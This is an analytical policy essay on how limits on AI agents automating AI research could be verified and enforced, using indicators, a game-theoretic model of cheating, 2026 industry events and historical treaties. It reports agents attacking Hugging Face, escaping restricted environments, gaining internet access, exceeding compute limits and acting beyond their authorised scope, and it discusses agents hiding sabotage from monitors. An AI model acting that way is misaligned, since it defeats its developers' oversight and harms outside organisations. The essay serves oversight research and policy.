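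Whether this works depends on how many people know about the violation. Suppose each person who knows has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. With 287 people, the number OpenAI listed for GPT-4, the chance that at least one reports it is about 94%. With a team of 20, the chance is about 18%, and in practice it would be lower because the company would choose its most loyal people.

Research agents make this worse, because a company that can replace most of its researchers needs fewer accomplices. The method that is readiest today will weaken as automation advances. Some people would remain, including managers and the staff who maintain the data centres. Baker and colleagues also suggest training the agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them. The company could undo that training, but whoever did so would know about the cheating.

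Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, by recruiting sources, intercepting communications or breaking into computers. In nuclear arms control, the IAEA often learned of violations from national agencies. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source, and other countries then have to take its word. Smaller countries would have to rely on the United States and China to watch each other.

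IFP wants American agencies to track where foreign competitors keep large amounts of compute and what they use it for. It expects intelligence gathering to play a large role if governments strike a deal before the technical methods for checking compliance are ready. The other options available today, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres, are intrusive. Enforcing a limit within one country is easier, because the threat of legal action may be enough without new technology.

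### A plan to build and test the tools

None of the technical methods is mature. IFP reports that, even on an optimistic count, barely 50 people in the world work on them. Funding has also been small. Baker and colleagues identified $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one family of secure devices, and an expected $2 million to $10 million more for related work in 2025.

IFP's August report, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), proposes a consortium of government, industry and philanthropists to speed this up. The consortium would begin by lending researchers the hardware they need, some of which AI companies and cloud providers could donate. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for building prototypes tens of millions.

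The consortium would then hold a cheating contest. Each team would get a small cluster drawing less than a megawatt, run real AI work on it and sign mock agreements with the other teams. Teams could win prizes by breaking an agreement undetected or by proving that another team had broken one. The contest is probably the most valuable part of the plan, because designers tend to overlook weaknesses that a motivated opponent would exploit.

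The last step is a complete data centre where outsiders can verify the work while intelligence agencies try to defeat the checks. IFP expects this to take a series of pilot projects. Baker and colleagues recommend a similar order, with development and pilots first, expert attacks second and mass production last. If companies installed millions of devices before experts had thoroughly attacked them, they might have to replace them all.

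### Indicators of automation

Companies could start reporting useful figures long before these tools are ready. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by a different team that Alan Chan also led, proposes 14 indicators:

| Source | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Experiments | AI's scores on research tasks; AI compared with people and mixed teams; how often monitors catch planted sabotage; misbehaviour in tests; yearly savings in compute |
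| Staff surveys | Use of AI and gains in productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Daily operations | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI's work; real attempts by AI to subvert research |
| Company records | Number and performance of researchers; how compute is divided; compute's share of research spending; what AI may do without approval |

Several of these would help to check a limit. For a rule on human approval, the list of what AI may do alone gives the official policy. Researchers' time records show how long they spend reviewing, and the defects found later suggest how carefully they looked. If a company reported complete human review but very little time spent on it and a growing number of defects, there would be reason to doubt that its reviews were careful.

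A regulator could combine two of the indicators from company records to estimate how close the research feedback loop is to sustaining itself. Suppose a company spends 80% of its research budget on compute, and agents use 30% of that compute. Agents then account for 24% of the budget. That share approximates α, the responsiveness of research to agents' work. An α of about 0.24 would be well below the threshold of 0.53 to 0.83 calculated earlier, but the regulator could track any rise towards it.

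Any single indicator can mislead. The number of human researchers might fall because of a funding shortage rather than automation, or stay high even as agents take over most tasks, because people become more valuable until agents can do the rest. Reported sabotage might fall because agents have learned to hide it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the indicators together.

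Some figures are easy to collect, including staff surveys and compute's share of spending. Others, such as defect counts, take more work because a company has to record which code came from AI and agree on what counts as a defect. Companies may also resist publishing figures that reveal their strategy or embarrass them. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that governments collect the sensitive ones confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. Officials could follow the trend from totals, but they could not tell whether a particular company had kept to a limit. To check that, an auditor would need the company's own figures and the records behind them.

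### What companies have to report now

The law requires companies to disclose very little about their research agents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require safety frameworks, but these need not cover automated research specifically. A company can therefore comply with both laws without disclosing how many research agents it runs, which models they use or how often people review their work. The New York law does not take effect until January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

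The European Union's rules have a similar gap. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite its code of practice for general-purpose AI alongside the two state laws, and conclude that current reporting frameworks either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify which indicators companies must report. They want governments to consider standard reports to officials and outside auditors on how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing and what incidents occur inside the company. Governments could also require independent tests before a company uses a new model internally. That would extend oversight to the period between finishing a model and releasing it, when a research agent may be most useful to its developer and hardest for outsiders to observe.

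California's SB 53 gives some protection to employees who speak up when they reasonably believe that their company's activities break the law or create a catastrophic danger, which IFP says could include automated research. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would strengthen protection nationally. But an employee who saw the company double its research agents might have nothing illegal to report, because no law limits how many a company can use.

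### Embedded evaluators and talks with China

Voluntary access for outside evaluators has advanced faster than the law. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic committed to the permanent outside evaluators Amodei had proposed, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

METR's November investigation of Anthropic is the best indication of what such access can achieve. METR saw enough to estimate how much the company's progress had sped up, but other outsiders could not check the conclusion because of Anthropic's redactions. A company that can choose its evaluators, restrict what they publish and end their access still largely controls the evidence. A binding limit would need evaluators whom the company could not dismiss and who had to report violations to someone who could act on them.

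Verification between the United States and China has barely begun. IFP recommended in August that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and prepare ways to verify them. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

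An incident channel might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't let either country inspect the other's data centres. The two governments could first use the talks to test verification tools together and learn whether a limit is worth negotiating.

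## Would competing developers keep the limits?

Inspections raise the chance of catching a developer that breaks a limit, but a developer will weigh that chance against what it could gain by cheating. If research agents can turn a small lead into a large one, that gain could exceed any penalty, and developers might break the limits even under careful inspection.

### A game between two developers

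Suppose two developers, A and B, agree to keep their newest models out of AI research, and either can secretly break the agreement. Let G be what a breach is worth to the company that commits it, and p the probability that inspectors detect it. Let C be what detection would cost the company in fines, cancelled contracts and lost trust. On average, cheating is worth G − p × C. A company that cares only about its own returns will therefore keep the limit only if:

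p × C > G

A company worth $1 trillion might expect a breach to raise its value by 2%, so that G is $20 billion. If being caught would cost it $30 billion and inspectors have a 50% chance of catching it, the average penalty is $15 billion, which leaves the company an average gain of $5 billion.

B faces the same choice. Suppose also that each company's breach costs its rival $25 billion in lost business. The table gives the average results in billions of dollars, with A's first.

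| | B keeps the limit | B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 0, 0 | −25, +5 |
| A breaks the limit | +5, −25 | −20, −20 |

A and B are each $5 billion better off breaking the limit, whatever the other does. So both break it and lose $20 billion each, although they would have lost nothing if both had kept it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI see their own position this way, since neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

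Better inspection could solve the problem in this example. If inspectors caught 80% of breaches, the average penalty would be $24 billion, and each company would do better to keep the limit whatever the other did. Earlier detection would also help. In the table, a company keeps its gain even after inspectors catch it. If they caught the breach early enough to take the gain away, say by making the company delete the improved model, then even with a 50% chance of detection, a company that broke the limit would lose $5 billion on average. But its staff would still remember any training method they had found through the forbidden research.

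### A prize that grows

If the research feedback loop accelerates, a breach becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. In the earlier illustration with r above 1 and no limits, a company's software doubles in quality for the first time after 4.5 months, the second time after about 8 months and the fifth time after about 14. Suppose a cheating company progresses at this rate while its honest rival takes 4.5 months for every doubling. The cheating company's software is about 1.2 times as good as its rival's after 8 months and about 3.7 times as good after 14.

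If the longer breach were worth $40 billion instead of $20 billion and C stayed at $30 billion, the company would cheat even if it knew inspectors would catch it. Regulators could raise the penalty, but no court can take more from a company than it owns, and a company that expected to dominate the industry might risk all of that. There might be no court able to punish a powerful government that broke a treaty. If r is below 1, the cheat's progress gradually slows, so the prize grows less and inspectors have more time.

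Anthropic described the same problem in its June paper on recursive self-improvement, which CFR quotes. It wrote that "the incentive to defect quietly is enormous", since a developer that kept going during a pause might come out ahead. A company might also cheat because it fears its rival will. The worst result in the table is to keep the limit while the other side breaks it, so a false rumour that a rival was cheating could be enough to end an agreement.

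Anthropic acknowledged in the same paper that a pause by one company alone mainly changes who leads, according to Dawn (2026). An agreement therefore has to include every serious competitor, and each additional competitor makes it more likely to fail. If six companies each had an independent 90% chance of keeping a limit, the chance that all six kept it would be about 53%.

Developers of freely downloadable models make the limits harder to keep. By the estimate cited earlier, those models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If every closed developer stopped for a year and open developers kept up their pace, open models would catch up after about four months and lead for the remaining eight. Open developers would probably slow down, because they get some of their methods from the leading closed developers. But companies that had agreed not to use their own newest models for research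 might use an equally good downloaded one, unless the agreement also covered downloaded models.

### What the companies did in 2026

The companies' behaviour over the past year supports part of this pessimistic case. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Dawn reports that the company would no longer hold back potentially dangerous AI if rivals were close to matching it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors continued, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic instead promised transparency and said it would match its rivals' safety efforts.

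The game predicts this outcome. A pledge that lapses when a rival gets close ends just when competition is strongest. But Anthropic did not cheat, because it had made the promise alone and changed it openly. The old pledge also limited the loop only indirectly. It could have stopped the company from training a successor, but not necessarily from using existing agents to do research.

Developers did stop some work later in the year, after their agents caused security incidents. OpenAI described its summer pauses in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) covers OpenAI's September pause.

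| Developer | What happened first | What the developer stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The same attack | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | It disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during tests | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
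| OpenAI | An agent in training got limited internet access on 20 September | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | 11 days |

The summer pauses affected particular training runs and tests, but they did not stop agents from writing code or running experiments for the next model. OpenAI's researchers used agents far more while some of its training was paused. Willison (2026) describes a chart from OpenAI in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from about $150 in early July to roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that spending rose because staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

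The September pause was much closer to a limit on AI improving AI research. It stopped OpenAI's strongest models from using tools, which research agents need to run code and experiments. Less capable models could apparently continue. Reports differ on the reason for the pause. Press Trust of India linked it to the agent that got onto the internet on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to summer incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI's later account supports the Press Trust of India report.

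OpenAI used the 11-day pause to have teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found ways out, and the company fixed the faults and tightened its monitoring. It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and decided for itself that it had met them. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had since patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)).

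So a developer will stop even its most valuable work, alone and within days, if the danger is immediate and the repair looks manageable. This counts against the simplest version of the race argument, in which nobody ever slows down first. But 11 days is too short to lose a lead, and another escape could have done OpenAI serious harm. The pause is weak evidence of whether the company would accept a year-long limit, particularly one meant to prevent dangers that had not yet appeared.

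On 28 September, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Withholding the model cost OpenAI revenue, so the decision is better evidence of restraint than a short pause. But this was a limit on release, and a company can still use an unreleased model for its own research. It may even have more compute for that if customers are not using the model.

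The next day, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. The auditors might raise p by finding broken promises, but C would still be little more than embarrassment. None of the promises limits how much work AI research agents may do.

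Amodei's September call to slow down has not yet produced a limit either. Anthropic committed only to hosting outside evaluators. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October for its first public sale of shares, and concluded that the company will not pace its research unless the rest of the industry does too (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026). On 9 November, Anthropic released two new versions of its strongest model, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Observer, *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey*, 2026). The releases broke no pledge, because Amodei had not promised to stop releasing models, but they show that a company can keep releasing them while calling for everyone to slow down.

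In an updated filing on 2 November, Anthropic disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The statement concerned future models. Anthropic had not found that any current model crossed the threshold, but it was still evaluating its data. It admitted that it had not always recognised a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one again (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). If Anthropic notices too late, it could break its own limit unintentionally.

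UA.News also reports that Anthropic does not currently expect Claude to be able to design and build frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight. The company was considering a policy change meant to preserve human control. The new rule would limit AI's role in AI research more directly than any of the pauses did, but Anthropic could remove it as easily as it removed the February pledge.

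### Self-improvement as a selling point

Developers also have to raise money, and Anthropic has told investors that self-improvement could increase its advantage over competitors. On 10 November the company began presenting its share sale to investors, offering 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). In the "Approach to compute" chapter of the presentation video, which is on Anthropic's website for the sale, co-founder Tom Brown describes what the company calls compute multipliers, discoveries that let it do more with the same hardware.

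These gains multiply. If one discovery made chips four times as productive and the next doubled that, the same chips would be eight times as productive. Anthropic calls this an advantage that will be hard for others to copy.

Anthropic published no transcript, but Willison made one with transcription software. In it, the company predicts that Claude will eventually find multipliers "entirely by itself", so that their number will "grow faster and faster". In the equation used earlier, multipliers raise A, the quality of software, so Anthropic is telling investors to expect the accelerating version of the loop. This sales claim doesn't establish that r is above 1, but it shows that the company wants investors to value the process that a limit would restrict.

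Anthropic also warns investors in the prospectus that new models might inherit faults that are "difficult to detect or remediate", and might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that the company wants investors to pay for "a race to more autonomous AI" even though it admits that safety work might fall behind. Mowshowitz reads self-improvement as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without it. If the company believes this, being the only developer to keep a limit could cost it far more than the 2% of its value in the example.

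Anthropic's spending plans add to the pressure. By 10 November it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, and many of them run until 2045. Observer reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, so a year at that rate would bring in $68 billion, slightly less than it owes for that year. It needs to keep growing, but many of its large customers have no long-term contracts and could leave quickly if a rival offered a much better model. Nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue came from two customers, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

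But a limit that applied to everyone would cost Anthropic less, because customers would have no better model to switch to and it could keep selling the models it already had. It also has enough money to last a while. Mowshowitz puts its funds before the share sale at $131 billion, nearly twice what falls due in the first year. Commercial pressure is therefore a stronger reason for a company to refuse a limit that binds only itself than to refuse one that binds all the leading companies.

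Anthropic's shareholders would find it hard to force the company to break a limit. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance their financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and an independent trust can choose most of the board (Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026)). These arrangements let managers give up profit for safety but do not require them to slow down, and competitors have different owners and rules.

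None of this deterred investors. By the fourth day of the presentations, they had ordered about six times as many shares as were on sale, NDTV Profit reports. Anthropic sold 980 million shares for $81.3 billion, according to tv3.lt's *„Claude“ kūrėja žengia į biržą*. The price, about $83 a share, was above the range it had first offered and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

### When agents break the limits

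The game assumes that a company decides whether to cheat, but in 2026 agents at OpenAI and Anthropic went beyond limits their developers had set. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A developer could sincerely promise to keep its agents within a compute cap, for example, and then find that some had obtained more compute elsewhere.

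Penalizing a company affects its agents only indirectly, by giving the company a reason to build better barriers and watch its agents more closely. This helps only if the company knows how to do so. OpenAI's tests in September found faults in barriers that it had already strengthened after the Hugging Face attack. An agreement between developers would therefore need to limit what agents can do, for instance by keeping their hardware separate, as well as what companies intend them to do.

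Accidents also make penalties harder to set. A company that lost $30 billion whenever an agent broke a limit would have a strong reason to hide the incident, but if it lost nothing, it could pass off a deliberate breach as an accident. One answer is to punish concealment much more severely than the breach, and to let a company that reports an incident promptly resume work once outsiders have checked its repairs. Rivals would also need to hear about accidents quickly, or they might mistake one for a deliberate breach and abandon their own limits.

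### Two older limits

People have restrained some powerful technologies for years. One example is heritable genome editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that future generations can inherit. At an international summit in 2015, scientists agreed that using it to start a pregnancy would be irresponsible until the safety questions were resolved and there was broad consensus in society. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies, five of them with exceptions, and that none explicitly allowed them.

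The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this limit. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited, and a third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. For years afterwards no other scientist announced such a birth, although some companies have since shown interest in editing embryos.

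Incentives help to explain why the limit on creating gene-edited babies largely held. He Jiankui gained little from breaking it, because no clinic or country would fall behind without them, and he was punished personally. Parents who wanted to avoid passing on a genetic disease could usually have doctors screen embryos instead. A child is also hard to hide for long, and a scientist who wants credit for the work has to reveal it.

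The Soviet Union had the opposite incentives with biological weapons. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. It then secretly expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat that also did ordinary pharmaceutical work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, but the government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty.

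The Biological Weapons Convention gave inspectors no right to visit laboratories, so the chance of being caught (p) was low. The penalty for being caught (C) was also low, because a country that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The gain from cheating (G) seemed large to Soviet leaders, who saw the weapons as a military advantage, and fear of a secret American programme made it seem larger. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the United States was running such a programme, although it had ended its offensive programme in 1969.

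The Soviet case also gives reason to doubt that someone will always report secret cheating. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. If each had had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, exposure would have been almost certain. But people's chances of speaking out are not independent when the same state controls their jobs, their travel and the police. Staff at an American company can speak to journalists much more safely, so such a company should find it harder to keep cheating in secret than an authoritarian government would.

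A limit on AI research agents would resemble the weapons convention more than the ban on edited babies. The forbidden work looks like ordinary work, it leaves no evidence as obvious as a newborn child, and a competitor could gain a great deal from it. Large training runs are more visible, another reason a limit on them might last longer than a limit on what agents do. Governments have built stronger inspection regimes for some weapons. Anthropic cites the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but adds, in the passage CFR quotes, that such regimes took decades to establish and that AI leaves less time.

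### What could change the payoffs

G, p and C can change, and several things could make a limit more attractive to keep. One is a shared fear of catastrophe. If a company worth $1 trillion believes that secretly running the loop would add two percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe that destroyed everything it had, it should count that as an expected loss of $20 billion, enough to cancel the gain in the example. According to Martin, within a day of Amodei's essay in September, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed with him about the need to slow down. If they meant it, their companies may already count some of this danger as a loss to themselves.

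Fear of the danger will hold a company back only if the company thinks its restraint makes the world safer. If it expects a rival to use AI to improve AI research anyway, it will see most of the danger as unavoidable. Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that if people can invent a technology, somebody eventually will. The same fear can therefore support a joint limit or speed up the race, depending on whether companies trust each other to keep the limit.

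Repeated dealings could build some of that trust. In the example, a breach earns $5 billion on average. Suppose that if inspectors catch it, the agreement collapses and each company loses $20 billion the next year by racing. If the chance of detection is 50%, a breach costs the company an expected $10 billion later, so keeping the limit is more profitable. However, this works only if the rivals will still be competing as equals the next year. A company that thought it could win the race outright within months would have little reason to care about retaliation. Joint limits are therefore easier to establish before agents can fully automate research, while no company can expect to win so decisively.

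The small number of chip suppliers could raise C. Nvidia, AMD and Intel lead the market for AI chips, and CFR notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates the manufacturing. If these companies, or the governments that regulate them, refused to supply a developer that broke a limit, that developer would fall behind, but slowly, because it could still use the chips it had. The threat would therefore not stop a breach that succeeded within months.

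Developers are also becoming less dependent on any single chip designer. Anthropic runs Claude on four families of chips. According to its presentation, the model Mythos got Claude working on AMD's chips in three days with almost no human help, a task that used to take dozens of engineers months. One designer's refusal to supply chips would therefore hinder a developer less than it once would have, though TSMC's manufacturing would remain a bottleneck. Suppliers might not want to enforce limits either. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners in a separate $26 billion purchase of Anthropic shares, and chip companies earn more when developers build faster, so governments would probably have to compel them to enforce the limits.

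Public pressure can also give developers a reason to keep the limits. Martin attributes the change in public opinion to the Hugging Face attack, evidence that people were trying to misuse AI for biological weapons, and growing experience of the technology. Altman said in September that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share sale. Pressure can also come from employees. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic warns investors that staff who joined because of its safety mission could lose trust in its managers. If enough of them left for a competitor after a breach, the company would lose part of the lead it had gained by cheating.

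Market pressure works against keeping the limits. AI shares fell after the September calls for a slowdown, and Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American economic output in 2027. A government that enforced a limit might have to accept weaker growth, so politicians as well as companies would be tempted to let it lapse. To keep the limit in place, public pressure would have to last longer than the news coverage of one incident.

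Laws could threaten executives with prison, which is harder to treat as a business cost than a fine. A $30 billion fine looks affordable to a company that expects to gain $40 billion by breaking the limits, but its executives cannot offset a prison sentence with a higher share price. But the prison terms in Sanders and Casar's bill would do little to deter a developer outside the reach of American courts, so the United States would still need an agreement with China.
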